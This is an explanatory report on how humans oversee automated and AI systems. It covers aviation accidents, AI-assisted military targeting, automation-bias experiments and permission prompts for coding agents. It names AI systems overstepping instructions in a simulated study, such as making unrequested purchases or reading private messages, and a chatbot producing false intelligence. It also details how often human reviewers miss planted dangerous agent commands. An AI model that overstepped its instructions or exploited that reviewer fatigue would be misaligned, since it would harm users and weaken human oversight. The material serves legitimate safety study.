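This reply is weaker where the safe response is less obvious. Burns notes that a heavily loaded transport plane might do better to turn away from a mountain than to climb over it. A fighter that pulls up from the ground could hit another aircraft, and collisions between aircraft cause about 24 percent of F-16 losses. AFRL has developed a version that guards against both ground and midair collisions, but avoiding another fighter means choosing among nine maneuvers and coordinating the choice with the other aircraft. Before flight tests planned for 2022, AFRL reported that the software was ready but that the aircraft still lacked a suitable data link.

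## Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX: pilots as the backup for automation

Airliners mostly rely on pilots to step in when the automation fails, whereas Auto GCAS steps in when a fighter pilot fails to react. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot switched off and the pilots lost control of an aircraft that could still fly. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed after false sensor readings caused software to push their noses down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would handle such a fault within seconds.

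### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the general problem decades earlier. It dealt mainly with industrial plants, where computers were replacing manual control. Designers who saw operators as unreliable tried to eliminate them, but still left them the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, including taking over when something went wrong.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that operators get little chance to practice while it is running. An experienced operator makes a few well-timed adjustments, but after years of only watching, the same person may overcorrect and make the process oscillate around its target. Knowledge fades too, because people best remember what they use often. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn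 it, but someone who has to take over in an emergency can't do that. Something is usually wrong when a person has to take over, so the job requires more skill than normal operation.

Watching an automated system for trouble is no easier. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge also says operators have "an impossible task" if they must judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do.

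Bainbridge's remedies depend on the process. If stopping is cheap and simple, the machine should shut down automatically. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its crew needs well-rehearsed responses that give them time to think. Operators could control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practice in simulators. Automation should also fail obviously, because a system that quietly compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and the same worry now applies to people who supervise AI agents.

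### Air France 447

On the night of May 31, 2009, Air France 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. About three and a half hours later, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructs what happened next using data from the flight recorders, which searchers recovered from the ocean floor after 23 months.

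Air France 447 measured its airspeed with pitot probes, small tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked them. When the computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

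| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | One copilot takes the controls and soon raises the nose |
| 11 | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 | The left airspeed display is correct again |
| 45 | The other copilot begins calling the captain |
| 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| About 61 | The airspeed displays agree again, and the aircraft is near its peak of about 38,000 feet |
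| About 97 | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea |

At first the aircraft needed only somewhat more thrust and gentle corrections to keep its wings level. Instead, the copilot who was flying pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, losing speed. BEA attributes his excessive first reaction to surprise and a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude, but it could not establish why he kept raising the nose. The other copilot noticed the climb and told him to descend, but the flying copilot's corrections were too small.

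The cockpit displays showed the pilots consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but no message identified the cause, which was unreliable airspeed readings. Both copilots had practiced for unreliable airspeed in a simulator in the preceding months, but without these messages. On Flight 447, they recognized that they had lost the speeds but never called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

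The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. BEA suggests that the copilot at the controls may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. An on-screen guide to where the nose should point also kept disappearing and returning, and it sometimes indicated that the nose should be higher.

Then the stall warning became misleading. The computers discarded the readings of the wing's angle whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the warning while the aircraft was still deep in a stall. When the copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped again.

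The captain had nearly 11,000 flying hours but had missed the first minute and a half of the emergency. To understand the situation, he would have had to question the copilots, and there was no time. BEA judged that recovery was by then barely possible at best. Bainbridge's point about the operator's picture of the process applies to him even more than to the copilots.

Flying hours are a poor measure of practice at flying by hand, because most of a long flight is spent in cruise with the autopilot on. The copilot at the controls of Air France 447 had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, but only 18 takeoffs and 16 landings. His training had not covered flying by hand at high altitude.

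This crew may have been less unusual than the outcome suggests. When BEA studied earlier cases of lost airspeed in cruise, it found that crews never performed the emergency maneuver and that nearly all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Those flights ended safely without the maneuver. But because the aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities concluded that the procedure kept the risk under control. Air France was already replacing the probes with a newer model, and had modified its first aircraft two days before the crash.

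### How MCAS worked

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions these tended to lift the nose when it was already high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

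MCAS activated based on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had a sensor for this on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one, so a broken sensor could trigger it in normal flight.

Each push lasted up to about ten seconds. A pilot could stop or reverse it with thumb switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed again five seconds after the pilot released the switches. To stop the cycle, the crew had to flip two cutout switches that disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor. They then had to adjust the stabilizer with a hand-turned wheel. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

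### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing's engineers considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, they assumed that pilots would readily recognize the fault, pull back on the control column, and immediately use the thumb switches to relieve the force. They also assumed that if MCAS kept pushing the nose down, pilots would follow the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer. ThePrint gives the assumed times as one second to recognize the failure and three more to react.

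On this basis, Boeing rated a mistaken activation in normal flight as "major," two steps below "catastrophic." The rating determined how reliable the equipment had to be. By convention, a major failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. According to the Indonesian investigators' briefing slides, reproduced in *Nine factors that contributed to Lion Air 737 MAX crash* (2019), the assumptions about pilots were among the reasons for accepting a single sensor.

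If a fault that would otherwise destroy the aircraft happens once in 100,000 hours, the aircraft meets the one-in-a-billion standard only if no more than one crew in 10,000 fails to stop it. If one crew in 100 fails, the fault will destroy an aircraft about once in ten million hours, which is 100 times too often.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the movement of the stabilizer and its direct effects. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The NTSB found that neither the tests nor the written analysis covered these alarms.

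Accounts differ on how severe the simulated fault was. Boeing told the NTSB that its tests had included MCAS moving the stabilizer to its limit. The Indonesian investigators, quoted by AirInsight, found that the tests had never let MCAS reach its full 2.5 degrees. Either way, the tests left out the confusion that pilots would have to work through before recognizing the fault.

### What the crews faced

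On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia took off in a 737 MAX whose left sensor read about 20 degrees too high. The stick shaker ran for the whole flight. After MCAS pushed the nose down several times, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and turned it off for the rest of the flight. The crew flew on to their destination. They took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognize and stop the problem, according to ThePrint, 55 times the assumed four seconds.

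The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft, with the same fault. They countered the first times MCAS pushed the nose down, and extending the flaps stopped the pushes for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few pushes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

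In November, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots about the symptoms of a false angle reading and to emphasize the cutout switches. On March 10, 2019, the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed shortly after takeoff and read 59 degrees higher than the right one. This crew did use the cutout switches, but the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling hard on the control column. About half a minute before impact, the electric motor was apparently on again. The crew made two brief corrections, MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft dived into the ground. All 157 people on board died.

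Investigators disagreed about the Ethiopian crew's part in the accident. Ethiopia's final report attributes the crash to repeated MCAS commands triggered by a false angle-of-attack reading (quoted in AeroInside, *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*). The American investigators agreed that MCAS played a role but argued that the report neglected the crew's performance. The NTSB (2022) published these comments itself because the Ethiopian report had left them out. The French investigators also published separate comments, according to Flightradar24.

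Better flying might have saved either aircraft. Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, summarizes the Indonesian findings as a combination of design, certification, maintenance and pilot errors. The safety analysis was still flawed, because it relied on ordinary crews responding correctly, and only one of the three crews known to have faced this fault in flight landed safely. Stopping MCAS was feasible but not shown to be reliable, as the US guide to manual actions in reactors uses those terms.

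After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly within ten seconds. Peter DeFazio, who led the congressional investigation, described the estimate at a hearing in December 2019.

### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months. Boeing announced in 2019 that the new MCAS would turn on only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never push harder than a pilot could counter with the control column. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020 and required simulator training for its pilots.

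The redesigned MCAS relies much less on pilots diagnosing a fault quickly. If one sensor fails, MCAS should stay off, and even if it pushed the nose down by mistake, the crew could still hold the nose up while they worked out what was wrong. They may still face a false stall warning and conflicting airspeeds, but software would not be driving the aircraft toward the ground at the same time.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA on the wider problem. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to reconsider every analysis that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and to account for all the alarms a fault could set off. It also asked the FAA to develop better ways of testing such assumptions and to require systems that show pilots which action comes first. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that there was no way to estimate how likely people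 were to make errors with a particular design.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the original certification had complied with the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) treated this as evidence against the rules, since two aircraft of a compliant design had crashed less than five months apart.

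The Air France pilots had to take over when the automation stopped, without the practice or information they needed. The MAX pilots were already flying by hand and had to identify and disable software that was counteracting their inputs. Better training in high-altitude flying would have helped the Air France crew much more than the MAX crews.

The stall warning on Air France 447 was genuine and the crew should have lowered the nose, but on the two MAX flights the warning was false and the nose was already too low. So a general rule to trust alarms, or to distrust them, would not have saved all three aircraft. The crews needed some way to tell which instruments were right.

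The safety analyses for the two aircraft had a similar weakness, however. The loss of airspeed readings on the Airbus was also rated "major", on the assumption that pilots would control the aircraft and then quickly diagnose the fault. BEA concluded that the accident did not support this assumption.

### Measured effects of automation on pilots

Experiments support part of Bainbridge's argument. In a 2016 study, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator, without the usual automatic guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, strayed farther from the correct path than short-haul pilots. The type of route a pilot flew, long-haul or short-haul, predicted the result better than the pilot's rank as captain or first officer.

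In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing a failed instrument. The sample was small, but the result fits Air France 447 well, where the crew's failure to understand the situation contributed as much to the crash as their poor handling of the aircraft.

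In 2013, Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies that they had practiced many times, including stalls. The pilots responded well when the emergencies came as they did in training, but when they came unexpectedly, responses were slower and varied much more from pilot to pilot. A test in which the crew knows what is coming will therefore make pilots look more reliable than they are.

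Research on automated cars has measured how long people take to resume control after passive monitoring. In a 2017 study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator. When the car asked them to take over, with no emergency, they took from about 2 to 26 seconds. The typical time was about 4.5 seconds after watching the road and 6 after reading. Drivers aren't airline pilots, and they might hurry more in an emergency. But the slowest drivers took several times as long as the typical one, so the typical time is a poor guide for designers, as it is with reactor crews.

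### Has automation made flying safer?

The safety record is the strongest reply to these concerns. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that airline passengers worldwide suffered one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. The risk fell to about a fortieth while cockpits became much more automated. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, about one in every 5.8 million.

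Automation probably accounts for much of the improvement in aviation safety, though better engines, weather forecasting, training and air traffic control also contributed. Autopilots do not get tired, and warning systems have prevented many crashes into mountains and other aircraft. Returning to routine hand-flying to preserve pilots' skills would probably cause more deaths than it prevented.

The safety record does not show that pilots are a dependable backup, because faults that test them are rare. Suppose that for every ten fatal accidents that would otherwise happen, automation prevents nine but weakens pilots' skills enough to cause a new one. Fatal accidents would still fall by 80 percent, but half of those remaining would happen because pilots failed to take over successfully. An airline could then gain a lot from better takeover training without giving up any automation.

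### One pilot in the cockpit, and AI

Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other rests, which would let airlines use smaller crews on long flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the proposal. The researchers reported in 2025 that they could not sufficiently demonstrate that, with current cockpits, this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. US airline rules require at least two pilots.

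On Air France 447, the captain reached the cockpit about 50 seconds after the first call for help, which is fast for someone who has been resting, but the aircraft was already in a deep stall. A lone pilot would have had to fly the aircraft, read the messages and call for help in that time. Having a second pilot does not guarantee a recovery either, since there were two in the cockpit throughout. An aircraft designed for one pilot at the controls would have to keep itself stable for the several minutes a sleeping colleague might need to wake up and understand the problem.

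EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation in November 2025, with comments open until February 2026. They cover machine learning systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leave more autonomous systems for later. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that have finished learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. The first kind is easier to certify because regulators can test the same version that enters service.

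Certifying an AI system's software would not show whether pilots can catch its errors. If a manufacturer counts on them to do so, it should have to test that in a simulator, with ordinary crews who don't know which error is coming and with every alarm the error would set off.

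## AI in military intelligence and targeting

A pilot who doubts one airspeed display can check another, but a commander who approves a strike usually can't inspect the target in person and depends on what analysts have written about it. If an AI system chose or wrote part of that material, the commander may have the authority to refuse and plenty of time to think, but still base the decision on false information.

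### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The military began planning an operation against the ship, but the report was false. CNN revealed the episode on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

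*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes how the mistake arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials checked the underlying intelligence more closely, found the error and stopped the operation.

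Commanders had treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. It looked like any other intelligence report, so they apparently had no reason to read it as a chatbot's answer. Another approval higher up the chain of command would have added little unless the person giving it checked the sources. Officers made a similar check in 1979, when they rejected a false missile warning after comparing the processed picture with direct sensor data. The officials in 2026 also had more time to decide, because a cargo ship moves slowly and aircraft can turn back.

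CNN relied on anonymous sources for its account of the episode, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not give the destination either. The accounts do not name the ship or the chatbot. One source said the intelligence report "almost started a war", but nobody knows how China would have reacted to a boarding.

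The accounts also don't explain why officials took a closer look. If the military always checks the raw intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, it has a safeguard that should work again. If one officer happened to be suspicious, the outcome was closer to luck, which also played a part in Petrov's case in 1983. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, and that the military has no common standard for catching them. Without a count of the false reports that got through, nobody can calculate what share were caught.

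### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). More than 150 people died, 123 of them children, according to a summary of a Bloomberg investigation in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026, *Bloomberg*). The highest count is at least 175, which Turse (2026) gave in March in *Pentagon Report*. By then, a Pentagon report had attributed the strike to an American "targeting error".

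The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, describes how the record stayed wrong. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital tool, but the tool wasn't linked to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times using satellite images that were seven years old, and nobody corrected the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

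Military planners have made this kind of mistake without AI. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had the wrong location for the intended target, a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to protect embassies still listed the Chinese one at its old address. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the target with colleagues, but the strike went ahead.

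AI's part in the Minab strike is harder to establish. American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and rank targets. According to The Decoder, the system included Anthropic's Claude model and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site. According to Vedomosti's summary, the Pentagon's internal investigation blamed outdated intelligence, satellite images that nobody had updated in time, and excessive trust in AI. Erfan also lists staffing cuts, but under a headline that blames AI much more simply than the findings do.

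The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress called for the release of the findings in July, but the findings were still unpublished in late October. The public therefore knows of them only through officials who spoke to reporters. Their accounts agree about the old data, but do not establish whether Maven identified the site itself or passed on an entry that planners already had, or what the people who approved the strike saw on their screens.

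"Excessive trust" could describe two different failures. Without Maven, analysts might have spent hours on the site and looked for a recent image. In that case, relying on the software removed a real chance to save the children. Or they might have accepted the database entry, as earlier reviewers had, in which case AI sped up the process without changing the result.

David Petraeus, a retired general who led American forces in the Middle East, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. This is plausible, but a person who saw only the official record would have thought they were approving a strike on a naval facility. Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command, which ran the campaign, had reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether the review included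 vetting.

The analyst's note was more than six years old when the missiles hit, so the military had years to correct the entry. Because the target was a building, the military could also have postponed the strike while somebody checked. Inaccurate information was a much bigger problem for the people approving the strike than lack of time.

Some targeting experts want software to compare the target list with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. This would directly address the failure at Minab because public maps provide evidence from outside the target database. The Pentagon has since announced an initiative on AI agents. These agents might find a note like the one from 2019 if they search all the intelligence databases, but they would repeat the official database's errors faster if they read only that one. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the original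 Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that commanders have no excuse for failing to verify their intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 there was hardly anyone to fill the jobs.

### Lavender

The most detailed allegations about how briefly people may review an AI system's suggestions concern Israel's campaign in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that gave residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. One possible sign was being in a chat group with a known militant. At its peak, the officers said, the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

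According to the investigation, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 percent of them correct. About two weeks into the war, the military approved general use of the lists. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and said a human added nothing except a "stamp of approval". Officers also said that the military allowed each strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

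If the error rate of 10 percent applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 would have been wrong. Checking that the target was a man could catch some of these errors, for example where a militant had given his phone to a woman. But the sources said that Lavender also flagged police officers, civil defense workers and people who shared a militant's name. Any man flagged by mistake would have passed the check.

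The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. The military and the six anonymous officers disagree about what the software did, but their accounts of the review could both be accurate, since an army can require an independent examination while some of its officers spend 20 seconds on it. Six officers' accounts also can't show how the whole military reviewed targets. A log of how long each review took and what the reviewer opened would be much better evidence.

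### How many targets people can check

If software proposes 1,000 targets a day and each needs 30 minutes of review, the reviews take 500 hours of work a day, enough to occupy about 63 people on eight-hour shifts without breaks. The table shows how the number of reviewers depends on the time per target.

| Time per target | Hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
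| 5 minutes | 83 | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 63 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 250 |

One person spending 20 seconds on each target could approve the whole list within one shift, and the organization could truthfully report that a human had reviewed every target.

Armies adopt these systems partly to reduce staff. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. With Maven, about 20 people in the corps could match the output of a targeting cell of about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

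Reviewers can do most of this work on fixed targets before the day of the strike. Two people could give 1,000 such targets half an hour each in a little over six weeks, leaving only a short check for recent changes before each attack. This is not possible for a truck or a rocket launcher that a drone found ten minutes ago. A commander can also let the number of reviewers limit the number of strikes. If 20 people spend 30 minutes on each target, they can check 320 a day, so 680 out of 1,000 would have to wait. The delay could do serious military harm if those targets were about to fire, but little if they were empty warehouses.

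### Experiments on automation bias

Even when reviewers have time and good evidence, they may defer to the machine. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students perform a simulated flight task while monitoring a set of gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without one. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65 percent of the time, although the researchers had told them the gauges were always correct.

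The same researchers later tested possible remedies. Students who were accountable for their overall accuracy made fewer of these errors, but two-person crews did no better than individuals. The crew result is a reason to doubt that a second approver will catch what the first missed if both see the same recommendation.

A more recent paper, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), reports two studies of a task closer to a targeting decision, with 558 people in total. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then decided from memory whether to fire a drone's missile at one of them. A robot or an AI program then gave a random recommendation. In the larger study, participants reversed their decision about two-thirds of the time when the recommendation contradicted it, and accuracy fell from roughly 70 percent to 50. They were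 untrained volunteers relying on a fading memory, so deferring was more reasonable than it looks. A commander who has never seen the target has even less information for judging an AI's recommendation.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to study who is most likely to defer to AI. Respondents identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after hearing advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make officers trust AI more without teaching them when it fails. But the sample represented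 the public, and officers may behave differently.

Expertise reduces the bias but does not remove it. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, which they could view in full, alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right in only 20 percent of cases and the most experienced in 46 percent.

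These studies used many more wrong suggestions than a good system would produce, so their percentages do not predict what would happen in a war. But rare errors may be harder to catch, because people check less carefully when a system is usually right.

### What US policy requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets after activation without further human intervention, and it permits such weapons under certain conditions.

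The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires developers to test a weapon under realistic conditions and show that it keeps to the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must end the attack or get new instructions from an operator. Controls must be understandable to trained operators and include clear ways to switch the system on and off. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in an urgent military need. The directive exempts some supervised defenses from the review, such as a ship's guns used against a sudden missile attack, because the crew could be killed while waiting for approval. People who authorize or operate the weapons must follow the laws of war.

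This directive covers how a weapon selects and attacks its target, and a chatbot that describes a ship's cargo is not a weapon. A missile sent to coordinates that a person approved is not an autonomous weapon either, even if software proposed the coordinates. The operation against the Chinese ship could therefore have gone ahead without breaching the directive.

Other rules do apply to AI that supports decisions. Under the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, systems should be traceable, reliable and governable, and staff should use appropriate judgment. But Schuler notes that military and intelligence organizations use different systems and safety procedures. The Pentagon is also pressing for speed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force, with AI support from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target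 to attacking it. A rule that fitted the ship incident would require every report to mark which statements came from an AI system and link those statements to the original evidence.

### Can faster analysis protect civilians?

Supporters of military AI can point to strikes in which people made terrible mistakes without it. On August 29, 2021, an American drone in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had followed an aid worker's car for hours and interpreted his ordinary errands as preparations for a bombing. The Air Force inspector general later found that the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch. Software that searched every frame for children might have alerted the crew in time.

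AI could also compare thousands of target entries with new satellite images each week, which no staff could do by hand. It does not get tired or grow attached to an early theory, and it could give analysts more time for doubtful cases. At Minab, even a crude program that flagged sites with a school on a public map might have caught the error.

Whether such tools reduce total harm depends partly on how the military uses the extra speed. Suppose staff without AI approve 100 targets a day and 5 percent are wrong, while AI raises the number to 1,000 a day but lowers the error rate to 2 percent. The military would then hit 20 wrong targets a day instead of 5. But if the campaign needed to hit the same 1,000 targets either way, AI would reduce total mistakes from 50 to 20.

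The first comparison applies when the number of targets was limited only by how quickly analysts could find them, and the second applies when military need fixes that number. +972's sources described constant pressure to produce more targets in Gaza, which suggests that the first comparison fits that campaign better. To claim that AI targeting benefits civilians, a military would have to set its target list by need, spend some of the time it saves on checking targets, and publish how many of its strikes hit the wrong people.

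## Approving the actions of coding agents

An officer who reviews a military target knows that a mistake could kill people, but a programmer who supervises an AI agent may get a hundred approval requests in a day, nearly all of them harmless. The programmer can refuse any request and usually has no deadline, but has to stay attentive through all the safe ones and often can't tell from a request what the action would do.

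### What a permission prompt asks

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and changes software. When asked to repair a login page, it reads the project's files, edits some of them, runs the tests, and tries again if they fail. It does much of this through shell commands, which are typed instructions that can, for example, install a program or delete a folder. The agent often has the same access to the computer as its user, so a bad command can erase work or upload passwords.

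A permission prompt pauses the agent, shows the user the next action and waits for a yes or no. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, showed these prompts by default before every file change and shell command when the company introduced an alternative to them in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

Suppose a coding agent's approval prompt shows `python3 setup.py`. This command runs the program in setup.py, a file many projects have. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a user who approves the command authorizes whatever the file contains, which the prompt doesn't show. If the agent wrote or downloaded the file a minute earlier, the user would have to open and read it to know what they were agreeing to.

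### How often people stop a dangerous command

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 percent of all commands. To measure users' attention, researchers would have to plant dangerous commands and record who refuses them.

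Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command when a coding agent asked for permission to run it. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. An automatic classifier, a second AI model that judges the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

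The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic had a stake in this result because it was arguing for replacing the prompts. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. But they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful.

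People did much better in an experiment with 113 participants from outside the software industry (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60 percent of the seven. They read descriptions in plain language and had few prompts to answer, more than a third of which involved an overstep. A developer's session is nearly the opposite in all these respects, so the low catch rate in Anthropic's test is probably due in large part to how the job is set up.

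Developers' own accounts also suggest that many don't read permission requests closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners. Of these, 48 percent said they read the requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Careful code review doesn't seem to carry over much to approving agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved some kinds of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents did this more often than those who didn't (70 percent compared with 43 percent). The difference remained after the researchers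 adjusted for how much people used agents, which could have explained it if heavy users both heard of more problems and approved more freely. Warning developers about these problems may therefore not make them read the approval prompts.

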